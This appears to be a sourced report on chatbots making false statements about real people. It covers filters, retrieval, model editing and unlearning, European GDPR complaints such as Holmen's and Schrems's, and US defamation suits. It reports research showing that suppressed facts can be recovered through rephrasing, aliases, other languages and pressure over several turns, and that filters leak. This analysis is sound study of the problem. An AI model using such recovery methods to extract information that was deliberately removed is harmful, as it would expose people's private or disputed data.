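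Filters also miss some copied text. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested a filter called MemFree as part of CoTaEval, a set of tests for methods meant to stop a model from reproducing particular texts. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete a sequence of words on the blocklist. If so, MemFree uses the next most probable token instead. This reduced long exact copies, but the replacement was often a misspelling, an extra space or a line break, after which the copying continued.

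In his draft, Volokh expected evasion to be rare because few users would bother. With MemFree, evasion took no effort from users, because the filter's own substitutions produced text that it could no longer detect. A filter that compares meanings rather than strings would catch more rewordings, but it would also block more harmless sentences about the same person.

### Supplying a correct source

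A provider can also change a model's input without changing its weights. When someone asks about Hood, the software could fetch a reliable report of the bribery case and add it before the question, perhaps with an instruction to rely on it. If the report calls Hood the whistleblower, the model is more likely to use that word, even if its weights favour "bribed".

If the passage isn't enough, a technique called context-aware decoding can strengthen its effect. The software runs the model twice, with and without the passage, and obtains two scores for each possible next token. It then combines them:

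final score = (1 + α) × score with passage − α × score without passage

The number α sets how much extra weight the passage gets. Suppose "whistleblower" scores 2 with the passage and 1 without it, while "culprit" scores 1 with the passage and 3 without it. If the passage gets no extra weight, "whistleblower" leads by 1 point, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as "culprit". Setting α to 1 changes the scores to 3 and −1, a lead of 4 points, which makes "whistleblower" about 55 times as likely.

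Wei and colleagues tested a reversed version of this technique that pushes answers away from a listed text. Because it runs the model twice, it cut the model's speed by nearly half. It had little effect on answers to ordinary questions, but when the software retrieved the listed text, the model's score on factual questions about that text fell from 40.5 to 5.7 out of 100.

Plain instructions are easy to add and sometimes work. Wei and colleagues gave Llama 2 models news articles and told them not to reproduce copyrighted text. They measured each method's win rate, which is how often its output was less similar to the article than the output of another method picked at random. The instruction raised the win rate from 25% to 59% for the smaller model, but only from 16% to 28% for the larger one, where MemFree reached 63%. These models date from 2023, and newer ones follow instructions much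 better, so the percentages are less useful now than the finding that the models still copied some articles despite the instruction.

An instruction such as "Do not say that Walters embezzled money" also gives the model the accusation, which it might repeat when a user asks what its instructions are. A provider with thousands of complaints couldn't include every correction in every conversation. It would need to look up the relevant one when a name appeared, after working out which person the user meant. A correct source helps only if the system finds it, rather than a page like the Hagrid article.

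### Editing one fact

Model editing tries to put the correction into the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the best-known method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To correct a model that completes "In the bribery case, Brian Hood was the" with "culprit", it would work roughly as follows:

1. Run the sentence through the model and save the numbers that each layer computes.
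2. Run it again with random noise added to the name, so that the model no longer produces "culprit".
3. Restore the saved numbers one layer at a time. Where restoring them brings "culprit" back, that layer matters for recalling the fact.
4. Change the weights of that layer so that Hood's name leads to "whistleblower".

In step 4, the layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers by a table of weights, *W*. Call the numbers that represent Hood *k*, and the output that would lead to "whistleblower" *v*. The method adds a correction to *W*:

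*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ, where *u* is chosen so that *u*ᵀ*k* = 1.

For Hood, the new output is *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, as intended. For someone else, whose numbers are *k*₂, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by *u*ᵀ*k*₂. The method sets *u* so that *u*ᵀ*k*₂ is small for most inputs, but the output can still change for people whom the model represents much like Hood.

The edit changes one way the model retrieves the fact, but a different question may retrieve it another way. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal recovered facts that had been edited out of models up to 38% of the time by rephrasing questions or inspecting intermediate layers. An edited model might therefore call Hood a whistleblower when asked about him by name, but still list him when asked who was guilty in the scandal.

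Editing methods also have trouble with facts that follow from the edited one. If an edit moves Binns from Cambridge to Oxford, the model should also change its answers about his colleagues and the city he works in. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits and found that the methods failed to make such changes consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, which is a reason to supply a source.

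Editing also requires a true statement to replace the false one. An editor can supply a person's correct employer or Hood's actual role in the case. It's less clear what should replace the claim that Walters committed embezzlement, since there was no such event.

### Unlearning a person

Unlearning aims to produce the model that the provider would have had if it had never trained on certain material. The sure way is to delete the material and train again from the start, which costs far too much to repeat for each complaint. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the usual shortcut as adjusting the weights to make a total like this one as small as possible:

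*a* × forget loss + *b* × retain loss + *c* × distance from the old weights

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the unwanted text. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at a sample of text that it should keep, and the last term discourages large changes to the model. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set the weight of each term. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses the usual training steps on the unwanted text and can quickly ruin the model's writing in general. Negative preference optimisation, a gentler method, makes smaller changes as the unwanted text becomes less probable.

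This goal suits true facts that the model has memorised, such as a home address, but it suits invented statements poorly. If no training document contained the quotation attributed to Binns, there is no source text to unlearn. A model trained on nothing about Binns would fill the gaps with plausible details, as it does for Mia Müller. Perfect unlearning of a person could therefore produce more false statements about them, unless the provider also trained the model to answer that it doesn't know.

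Researchers commonly use two benchmarks. One, TOFU, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The tester trains a model on all of them, has it unlearn some of the authors, and compares it with a copy trained without those authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. TOFU's *forget quality* score is the *p*-value of a statistical test for differences between the two models. A value near 1 means the test found almost no difference, and one below 0.05 means the difference is clear. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.99 for a new method, ERUF, when it removes a tenth of the authors.

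RWKU is closer to a real complaint. The tester gets the names of 200 famous people but none of the documents the model learned from. The questions include fill-in-the-blank sentences and trick prompts, and some check whether the model can still answer correctly about related subjects.

Results on RWKU are much weaker. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) reached 11% unlearning effectiveness while keeping 98% of the model's usefulness in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. For each person, they listed 50 revealing terms, such as names of works or relatives. During training, the model answers each question several times. An answer scores 1 if it contains none of the terms and 0 otherwise, and training favours answers that score above their group's average. If one answer in four avoids the terms, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so that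 answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6. Because the score only checks for the listed terms, an answer that conveys the same fact in other words would also score 1.

### Damage to other people's information

Wei and colleagues measured how unlearning affects knowledge that a provider wants to keep. They trained a Llama 2 model on news articles, had it unlearn some of them with four standard methods, and asked it factual questions. Before unlearning, the model scored about 40 out of 100 on both groups of articles. Afterwards, it scored between 17 and 28 on the articles it was supposed to stop copying, and between 16 and 26 on the others. Unlearning therefore damaged the model's knowledge of the other articles at least as much as its knowledge of the targeted ones.

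CoTaEval treats the loss of facts as damage because copyright protects wording, not facts. A person who complains about a statement usually wants the fact itself removed, so losing facts from the listed articles would be partly intended, but losing them from other articles would not. None of the eight methods compared did well on every measure.

More recent work suggests that the damage is greatest for items similar to the deleted one. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared models after unlearning with models retrained from scratch. When they removed the digit 9 from a program that reads handwriting, accuracy fell most on the digits that the program represented as most similar to a 9. For a simple linear model, they proved that the extra error grows with the square of the similarity, so halving an item's similarity to the deleted one cuts its extra error to about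 a quarter.

These experiments used images, and a language model could behave differently. If the pattern carries over, the people most at risk when a provider makes a model unlearn information about a convicted fraudster are his co-defendants, his relatives and others with similar names. In the experiments, further training on the material to be kept restored the examples in that material, but not always new ones similar to what had been deleted. A provider that tests its repair on general knowledge questions would miss this kind of harm, and would need to ask the model about the people connected to the fraudster or with names like his.

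### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

A model can stop using a person's name and still reveal information about them. Mahmood and colleagues measured both in Llama 3.1 8B after five unlearning methods. They counted how often the model's answers contained the name, then tried to recover the information indirectly through aliases, descriptions, other languages and pressure over several turns.

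| Method | Answers containing the name | Information recovered indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Not reported | 64% |
| OPT-OUT | 50% | 54% |
| SimNPO | 73% | 75% |
| LUNAR | 56% | 70% |
| ReGLU | 2% | 72% |
| ERUF | 1% | 20% |

ReGLU would pass a simple check because the name has almost disappeared, but indirect questions recovered slightly more than from the original model. ERUF did far better. It finds the pattern of internal activity that marks a particular person, weakens it, and then trains the model to behave the same way without that intervention. However, Mahmood and colleagues designed ERUF, and they concede that the rival methods were not built to resist these attacks.

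ERUF also worked unevenly. A smaller Llama model never produced the name after treatment, yet words associated with the person were about three times as probable as before. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, they were 11 times as probable. Mahmood and colleagues claim to have weakened the information, not deleted it.

The choice of score can even change which method ranks best. Xu and colleagues discuss a comparison on TOFU in which the GradDiff method suppressed the target strongly but did badly on a privacy test. Leaving out that test moved GradDiff ahead of the other methods. A provider that reports successful unlearning tells readers little unless it names the questions it asked, the neighbours it checked and the attacks it tried.

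### Copies outside the model and later versions

Changing a model's weights does not remove copies of the information stored elsewhere. An old address may pass from a web page into a search index, a stored summary and a saved answer, and any of these can make it reappear. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment on assistants that keep notes about earlier conversations. When researchers deleted the original records but left the summaries, they could still recover about a fifth of the test secrets by questioning the assistants. Rewriting the summaries halved that share, and only deleting both the records and the summaries reduced it to zero.

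Conversely, a model's weights can retain information that has been deleted from an assistant's memory. In a medical test that Xu and colleagues also report, a combined method removed the target entries from the memory, and searches no longer found them, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly from its weights.

Xu and colleagues conclude that tests on models have not yet shown whether a removal lasts through later updates. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from where each remedy stores its change. An edit to the weights is lost when the provider trains new weights, but a list or source outside the model can carry over to the new version.

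| Remedy | What it can fix | What it damages or misses | After a new model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a name | Any statement that uses the name | Hides true statements and everyone with the same name; misses descriptions without the name | Carries over if the provider keeps the list |
| Filter on a name and an allegation | A specific false accusation | Misses rewordings; can block a true statement about a namesake | Carries over, but new wordings need new tests |
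| Correct source or instruction | Wrong, confused or outdated facts with a reliable source | Fails if the system doesn't find the source; repeats a source's errors | Carries over if the new version uses the same source |
| Model editing | A wrong fact with a known replacement | Misses rephrased and related questions; can alter similar people | Provider must repeat it on the new weights |
| Unlearning | Memorised facts, such as an address | Harms related knowledge; indirect questions can recover the fact; may encourage invention | Lost if the provider trains on the same material again |

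## Complaints under European data protection law

By April 2024, OpenAI had told at least two Europeans that it could stop ChatGPT from mentioning them but could not correct a false detail about them. Both complained to a national data protection authority. A year later, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as a murderer also complained to one. No regulator seems to have decided any of the three complaints, but the letters and case logs show what happens when people try to use their GDPR rights against a chatbot.

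### A paper with the wrong title

In early 2023 Łukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy and security researcher, asked ChatGPT for his own biography. The answer gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers, and another credited him with articles he had not written. On 27 March he emailed OpenAI, asking it to correct the paper's details and to tell him what data it held about him and where that data came from.

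Gawronski's *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data* (2023), which he later filed as Olejnik's lawyer, sets out OpenAI's replies. OpenAI first treated Olejnik's request as fulfilled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. On 18 April it wrote that it was "unable to change the information" but could prevent ChatGPT from generating his name if he wanted.

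OpenAI answered Olejnik's access request with a list of the data it held on him as a customer, such as billing details, IP address and chat history. It left out the text used to train its models. The only sources it mentioned were public ones "such as the Internet" and unnamed third parties. The correspondence went on until June, but Olejnik writes in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity* that he never received a comprehensible explanation.

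Gawronski also relies on ChatGPT's answer that it had worked out Olejnik's gender from photographs and biographies. This is weak evidence because a chatbot generates explanations of its own workings in the same way as any other text, so they may be just as false as the paper's title.

Olejnik complained to the Polish authority in August 2023, and the authority confirmed that it was investigating, according to Silicon UK's *Poland Probes OpenAI Over Data Protection Worries*. *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) reports that the authority had still not reached a decision in March 2025. No outcome appears to have become public since.

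### A wrong date of birth

The second complaint came from noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him instead of responding that it did not have the information.

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to rectify or erase Schrems's incorrect date of birth because it had no way to correct data. It could filter prompts containing his name, but this would have blocked all information about him. Giving the correct date might not have been better for him, since it would have told every user when he was born. An answer that the date was unknown would have been accurate and more private.

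noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, its log of the case, shows how slowly the complaint moved. The Austrian authority received it on 29 April 2024 and tried to arrange a settlement in May. In June, OpenAI sent Schrems a fuller answer to his access request, which noyb still considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone, and in January 2025 the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), passed it to a complaint-handling unit. It was still pending around October 2026, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases.

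### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had two sons, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he was sentenced to 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. None of this had happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to the gap between two of his own.

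Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply, according to the complaint noyb filed for him with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025 (noyb, 2025). (Norway applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU.) The complaint rests only on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). In it, noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and "fine-tune" the model (train it further) until it produces accurate results about Holmen, and also suggests a fine. Because the complaint doesn't rely on the right to rectification, a ruling might leave open what a company must do when a person invokes that right.

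By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT was searching the web to answer questions about people and had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false data may remain inside the system, and that nobody can be sure it has gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. But if the model made up the story from likely words when Holmen asked, there may never have been a stored falsehood to delete. A single answer from ChatGPT can't show which explanation is right.

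The Decoder, a technology news site, could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four rival chatbots, though this is unsurprising if web search had already changed ChatGPT's answers. It pointed out that nobody could rule out the influence of earlier prompts without the full chat history. noyb replied that ChatGPT's memory feature had been off and that other accounts could reproduce the answer, but it did not share evidence of this.

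noyb had named OpenAI's American company as the respondent, arguing that the Irish office mostly sold products and had no real control over the model. The case went to Ireland anyway. By June 2025 the DPC was leading it, and noyb still listed it as pending about 20 months after filing, in November 2026.

### A deletion that lasted a few days

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on trials in Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself, and it described him as a convicted child molester, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a fraudster. According to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot also gave his address, telephone number and directions to his home. Bernklau suspects that the software attributed to him the crimes he had reported on.

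The Decoder found that the sources Copilot cited included videos about a Hitler museum and a footballer singing the national anthem. Only the fourth video was by Bernklau. A Microsoft employee who compared the accusations with the cited pages would therefore have found nothing to support them.

Futurism's *This seriously violates my human dignity* reports that prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint because no real person had originated the claims. Microsoft promised Bavaria's data protection authority that it would delete the false content. The accusations disappeared after the authority contacted the company, then came back a few days later. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the company had made a change that was meant to last. Any fix may have missed some wordings of the question, or the answer may have varied by chance.

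The Decoder found that Perplexity, an AI search service, repeated the accusations when summarising an article about the case, but correctly named Copilot as their source. A filter that blocked any text linking Bernklau's name to the alleged crimes would also block this accurate account of Copilot's error.

### A complaint closed without a reply

The DPC has closed at least one complaint about ChatGPT, though the complaint concerned access to personal data rather than a false answer. In June 2023 a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. They were dissatisfied with the response and complained to the Dutch authority that October. The case reached Ireland in April 2024, and the DPC wrote to OpenAI about it in September.

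According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI said it could not supply everything because its training text has no index of people. The company could search the text for something specific, such as an email address, but would miss other passages about the same person. It found no instance of the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training.

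The complainant was still dissatisfied in their last message recorded by the DPC. The DPC asked them to get in touch if they did not accept the outcome, heard nothing, and recorded the complaint as resolved "in its entirety". People stop replying for many reasons, including exhaustion after nearly two years, so a regulator's count of amicable resolutions is a poor measure of how many complainants got what they wanted.

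| Complainant | What they disputed | Company's response | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olejnik (Poland, 2023) | A paper's title and date | Blocked his name; could not correct the details | Undecided in March 2025 |
| Person in the Netherlands (2023) | Incomplete access to data | Supplied some data; could not search training text by person | Closed in May 2025 |
| Schrems (Austria, 2024) | Date of birth | Could block his name but not correct the date | Pending in about October 2026 |
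| Bernklau (Germany, 2024) | Accusations of serious crimes | Promised deletion | Accusations returned within days |
| Holmen (Norway, 2025) | Accusation of murdering his sons | Template reply | Pending in about November 2026 |

### Who takes a complaint to a regulator

These complainants are not typical. One runs a group that brings test cases, another is an expert whose law firm worked for free, and a third is a journalist whose story a broadcaster picked up. noyb had a strong reason to choose an accusation as shocking as the one against Holmen. People had no need to complain if OpenAI fixed their problem privately, and they could not complain about false answers they never discovered. The five cases therefore cannot show how often chatbots defame people or how often providers refuse to help.

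One case can disprove a general claim, though. Olejnik's letters show that a provider refused to correct a simple, checkable fact, and Bernklau's case shows that a company's promise to a regulator did not guarantee a lasting fix. Both findings concern systems from 2023 and 2024, and providers may now do better by retrieving correct sources.

The cases provide no evidence about dishonest complaints. All four people who disputed an answer seem to have been right, so no regulator had to deal with someone trying to hide a true conviction. noyb's case list adds little evidence. In about October 2026 it contained 20 complaints about AI, of which 14 were pending. noyb had lost the other six, all against Meta over its plans to train AI on people's posts.

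### Whether an invented statement is personal data

Under the GDPR, OpenAI has a duty of accuracy to Holmen only if the murder story is personal data about him. False information can be personal data, since otherwise nobody could use the right to have it corrected. The story gives Holmen's full name, home town and number of sons, which leaves little doubt that a reader could identify him.

The opposing argument is that the model had no information about a murder and merely added likely words to a name Holmen had supplied himself, so the rest was fiction. Binns and Edwards take a similar view of the Mia Müller example.

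Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. If a user asks for a crime story with his neighbour as the murderer, the result looks like fiction. The output about Holmen looked like a news summary, with a date, a place and a prison sentence. This test suits the harm better than one based on how the model works, because an employer who reads the output cannot tell whether it came from a stored fact or a chance sequence of words. The test is harder to apply when a statement is shared without its context, since the neighbour's crime story could look like fact to someone who sees only a screenshot of one paragraph.

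### Whether the weights contain personal data

The dispute about weights determines whether a company has to correct the model itself or only its inputs and outputs. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training splits text into tokens and records numerical relationships between them, so no part of the model refers to a particular person. The authority accepted that attackers can sometimes extract training text, but thought this usually took too much effort to count as a means that anyone was reasonably likely to use. On this view, people could still demand access, correction or erasure for the system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself.

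The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, declined to adopt such a general rule. In Opinion 28/2024, issued that December at the DPC's request, it said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data by asking it ordinary questions, must be insignificant, taking into account the means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators must assess each model separately.

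Hamburg's argument about tokens is the weaker part of its case. A compressed photograph contains no recognisable face until software opens it, but nobody would call the file anonymous. If a model reliably gives a person's correct birthplace when asked, it is hard to see why the form of storage should matter. Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger, at least for people who barely appear in the model's training data. Staufer's tests found that models differ in how much they have learned about lesser-known people.

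The Board's approach can take account of such differences, but a provider cannot know in advance what a regulator will decide. The Board does not put a number on "insignificant", and the same model might hold personal data about a celebrity but none about a little-known person. The test also suits memorised facts better than invented ones. Someone can try to extract Schrems's real date of birth from a model, but the murder attributed to Holmen was invented, so the training text held no record of it to extract.

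If the Hamburg data protection authority is right that a model's weights contain no personal data, a company that reliably keeps a false statement out of its answers has dealt with all the personal data involved. Otherwise, the company may also have to change the weights, which is much harder to do reliably.

### Whether a warning is enough

OpenAI warns users in ChatGPT's interface that the chatbot can make mistakes, and in its terms that output may not accurately reflect real people. The wording of Article 5(1)(d) gives OpenAI some support for relying on these warnings, because accuracy is assessed "having regard to the purposes" of the processing. If the purpose is to produce likely text, and users know this, a false sentence may still be consistent with that purpose.

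noyb's lawyers reply that a company can't publish a falsehood and then excuse it with a small notice. A task force of the European regulators took a similar position in May 2024. It thought that users were likely to take ChatGPT's answers about people as fact, and concluded that warnings help with transparency but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. The task force's report does not bind a court. But the argument from purpose has also become weaker since OpenAI added web search, because a company that offers to look people up can hardly maintain that its answers are not meant to inform.

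A warning under every answer also doesn't show readers which sentence to doubt. The false story about Holmen would have carried the same notice as a correct answer about the population of Trondheim. A note marking a particular statement as disputed is therefore more useful.

### Whether blocking a name counts as correction

Gawronski argues that OpenAI gave Olejnik a remedy he had not requested. Rectification would have replaced the wrong title with the right one. OpenAI instead blocked his name, which stopped users from seeing the data but did not erase it. Gawronski argues that this was a restriction of processing under Article 18 of the GDPR. noyb makes the same point about Schrems and adds that the accuracy principle applies to data a company keeps internally as well as data it shares.

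OpenAI said it could not change the statement but offered to stop it from appearing. In its privacy policy at the time, OpenAI warned that it might be unable to correct every inaccuracy and gave people a form for requesting removal instead. According to The Decoder, the regulators' task force did not accept technical difficulty as an excuse. But the accuracy principle lets a company erase inaccurate data instead of rectifying it, so a narrow and reliable block might satisfy that principle even if it did not satisfy a request for rectification under Article 16. Such a block would give a person falsely linked to a made-up murder most of what they want.

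A block on the whole name is harder to defend. When Olejnik reported an error in one paper title, OpenAI offered to remove his name from ChatGPT's answers altogether, which for a researcher is worse than the mistake. But a surgeon with a disciplinary record could find that offer very attractive. He could truthfully report that ChatGPT had his graduation year wrong and, if OpenAI responded the same way, his disciplinary record would disappear from ChatGPT's answers along with the error. The right to erasure requires weighing the public's interest in the record, but nobody would have done so.

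A company could close this loophole by correcting only what the complainant has shown to be false, but the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much proof companies may demand. In *Deldits* (March 2025), Hungarian officials had registered a refugee, a transgender man, as female and refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The court held that a person seeking rectification may have to provide relevant and sufficient evidence of the inaccuracy, within reason, but that the state could not demand proof of surgery.

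OpenAI could reasonably have asked Olejnik for a link to his paper. It is less obvious what Holmen should provide, since few people keep documents showing that their children are alive and that they have never been to prison. An official certificate might help, but it would be simpler for a reviewer to search the news. According to the answer, the Norwegian media had covered the crime widely, so finding no reports of it would be strong evidence that it was invented.

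### Italy's fine and the Court of Rome

Italy's data protection authority acted much faster than the others. It blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and lifted the ban after OpenAI agreed to several changes, including ways for people to request correction and erasure. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

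ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) lists the violations the authority found. OpenAI had not reported a data breach, had no valid legal basis for training its models, explained its use of data poorly, did not check users' ages and had not run an earlier campaign as ordered. None of these violations concerned false answers about people, so the fine would have done little to settle the complaints above even if the court had upheld it.

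The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026. It ruled only on which regulator had the power to act, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop*, a company that operates across Europe answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the DPC formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment in February 2024. Italy had opened its case in January 2024 but did not issue the fine until November.

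The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before February 2024, and it sent Ireland only its files on continuing violations. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if the company gains an EU establishment before a final decision. It saw no basis for treating completed violations differently, because a regulator would then have to decide what the company had done wrong before knowing whether it had any power over the case. It also found that no exception applied, including the one for urgent measures. But it split the legal costs because the question was new.

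The same reasoning would defeat a central argument in Olejnik's complaint. Gawronski had told the Polish authority that the one-stop-shop did not apply because people in the US made the decisions about ChatGPT. The Rome ruling doesn't bind Poland, but ADVANT Nctm notes that other national regulators had already handed their OpenAI files to the Irish DPC. The firm expects the DPC to also take up the Italian allegations, which the court left undecided.

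With a single regulator, companies avoid contradictory orders from some thirty countries, and Holmen and Schrems could get one answer that applies in all of them. But if that regulator is slow, it delays everyone. noyb predicted this in Holmen's complaint, accusing OpenAI of seeking "protection by inaction" in Ireland. The time the DPC has taken is consistent with that suspicion, but the DPC may also be slow because the legal questions are new and it must consult its counterparts on them.

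### Ireland's supervision and the Digital Omnibus

The DPC puts much of its effort into talking to companies before they launch a product. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes five years of this voluntary supervision, which the DPC keeps separate from complaints and formal inquiries. The number of these discussions about AI rose significantly, partly because of generative AI. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the regulator claims compliance has improved significantly and expects more cases about AI agents.

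Early advice can affect far more people than a ruling on one man's date of birth. A regulator might, for example, persuade a company to make its chatbot decline questions about private individuals when it has no source. But the people described in false answers take no part in these discussions. The report's chapters on data protection cover transparency, legal grounds, objections, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none is devoted to accuracy or rectification.

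EU governments are negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that includes the GDPR amendments. In September 2026 noyb attacked a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the governments' talks. According to noyb's *AI*, the proposal would put AI companies' interest in profit above Europeans' fundamental rights. Schrems warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for these companies.

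That dispute is mainly about whether companies may train on personal data, but it could affect people who want statements removed. Unlawful processing is one of the grounds for erasure, so a clearer legal right to train would make it harder for a person to have a true fact erased on that ground. A claim that a statement is false would not depend on whether the training was lawful. The governments' October position keeps the current definition of personal data, which would leave the DPC and the courts to resolve the arguments over invented statements and model weights.

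## Defamation suits against AI companies

While the European regulators deliberated, other people and businesses sued AI companies for defamation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine such claims in the US by June 2026. Hardly any have reached a final decision, so most of the facts below are allegations. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case has decided only that the plaintiff could win if the allegations are true.

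| Dispute | Statement | Notice to the company | What reportedly followed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood and OpenAI | Guilty of bribery | Threat to sue, 2023 | ChatGPT could not write his name in late 2024 | None |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Embezzlement | None before the answer appeared | Only one person received it | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | Another man's terrorism conviction | Unclear | Unclear | None on fault |
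| Starbuck v. Meta | Took part in the Capitol riot | Unclear | Settlement, August 2025 | None |
| Wolf River v. Google | Sued by the state attorney general | Date unclear | Google says it fixed the problem quickly | Sent back to state court |
| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault, a shooting and more | Posts on X from 2023; two legal letters in 2025 | 22 more false answers alleged | Dismissal refused, July 2026 |
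| Keene v. Google | Life sentence for murder | Three complaints in 2025 | Alleged apologies, then a similar answer in 2026 | Partly survived, September 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and X | A court found him responsible for fraud | Alleged, date unclear | Answers allegedly continued | None by June 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | Dubious business practices | Cease-and-desist letter, 2026 | Google did not correct the answers | Temporary injunction |

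### Disputes that ended without an answer

Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over ChatGPT's false bribery accusation against him. No judgment followed, and by late 2024 ChatGPT could not write his name. Hood was a mayor with press attention, so his experience does not reliably show how OpenAI would treat a letter from an unknown person.

CJR's *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (2024) reports that Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in Maryland over a Bing answer that confused him with a convicted terrorist. The two men spell their first names differently. No court appears to have decided whether Microsoft was at fault.

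Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025. Its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The two sides settled that August, and Starbuck then advised Meta on AI bias. The settlement may have served him better than a judgment, but it meant that no court ruled on what Meta had to do once it knew about the error.

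### A reader who did not believe the answer

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document, and the answer contained an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Walters. OpenAI first argued that nobody had published anything. It called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" whose users own the output and are responsible for it, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024). The Georgia court let the case continue in January 2024.

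OpenAI won in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. Riehl had received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before, had accepted terms warning of incorrect output, and had received replies saying it could not provide what he wanted. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the accusation as fact. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* adds that Riehl was "always skeptical" and that Walters admitted the answer had not harmed him.

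Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the judge rejected this argument because it amounted to strict liability, meaning liability without fault. She also classed Walters as a public figure in debates about gun rights, so he needed to prove actual malice. OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce hallucinations were evidence against actual malice.

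Nobody had told OpenAI about the accusation before Riehl received it, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this answer would probably be false. The Georgia ruling therefore does not settle what should happen to a company that has read a complaint and kept producing the same accusation.

### How a complaint changes the question of fault

When a newspaper prints a libel, the plaintiff can investigate what the reporter and editor knew. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor interviewed by CJR, says defamation law presupposes "a real human speaker with a real human state of mind". No employee at OpenAI chose the words about Walters, but someone at a company can learn of a particular false statement from a complaint, so Volokh thinks ignoring the complaint could amount to actual malice.

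A public figure who relies on a complaint still has several things to prove, with what US courts call clear and convincing evidence:

- The company had actual malice about the particular statement.
- The people who knew were responsible for what the system produced. Lawyers describe this as "bringing home" the state of mind to someone in the organisation.
- The system gave the false statement to somebody other than the plaintiff afterwards.

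Receiving a denial cannot alone establish the first point. Otherwise a surgeon could turn an accurate report of a disciplinary finding into a libel by writing a letter calling it false. A complaint carries more weight if it includes proof, or if the company agrees that the statement was wrong.

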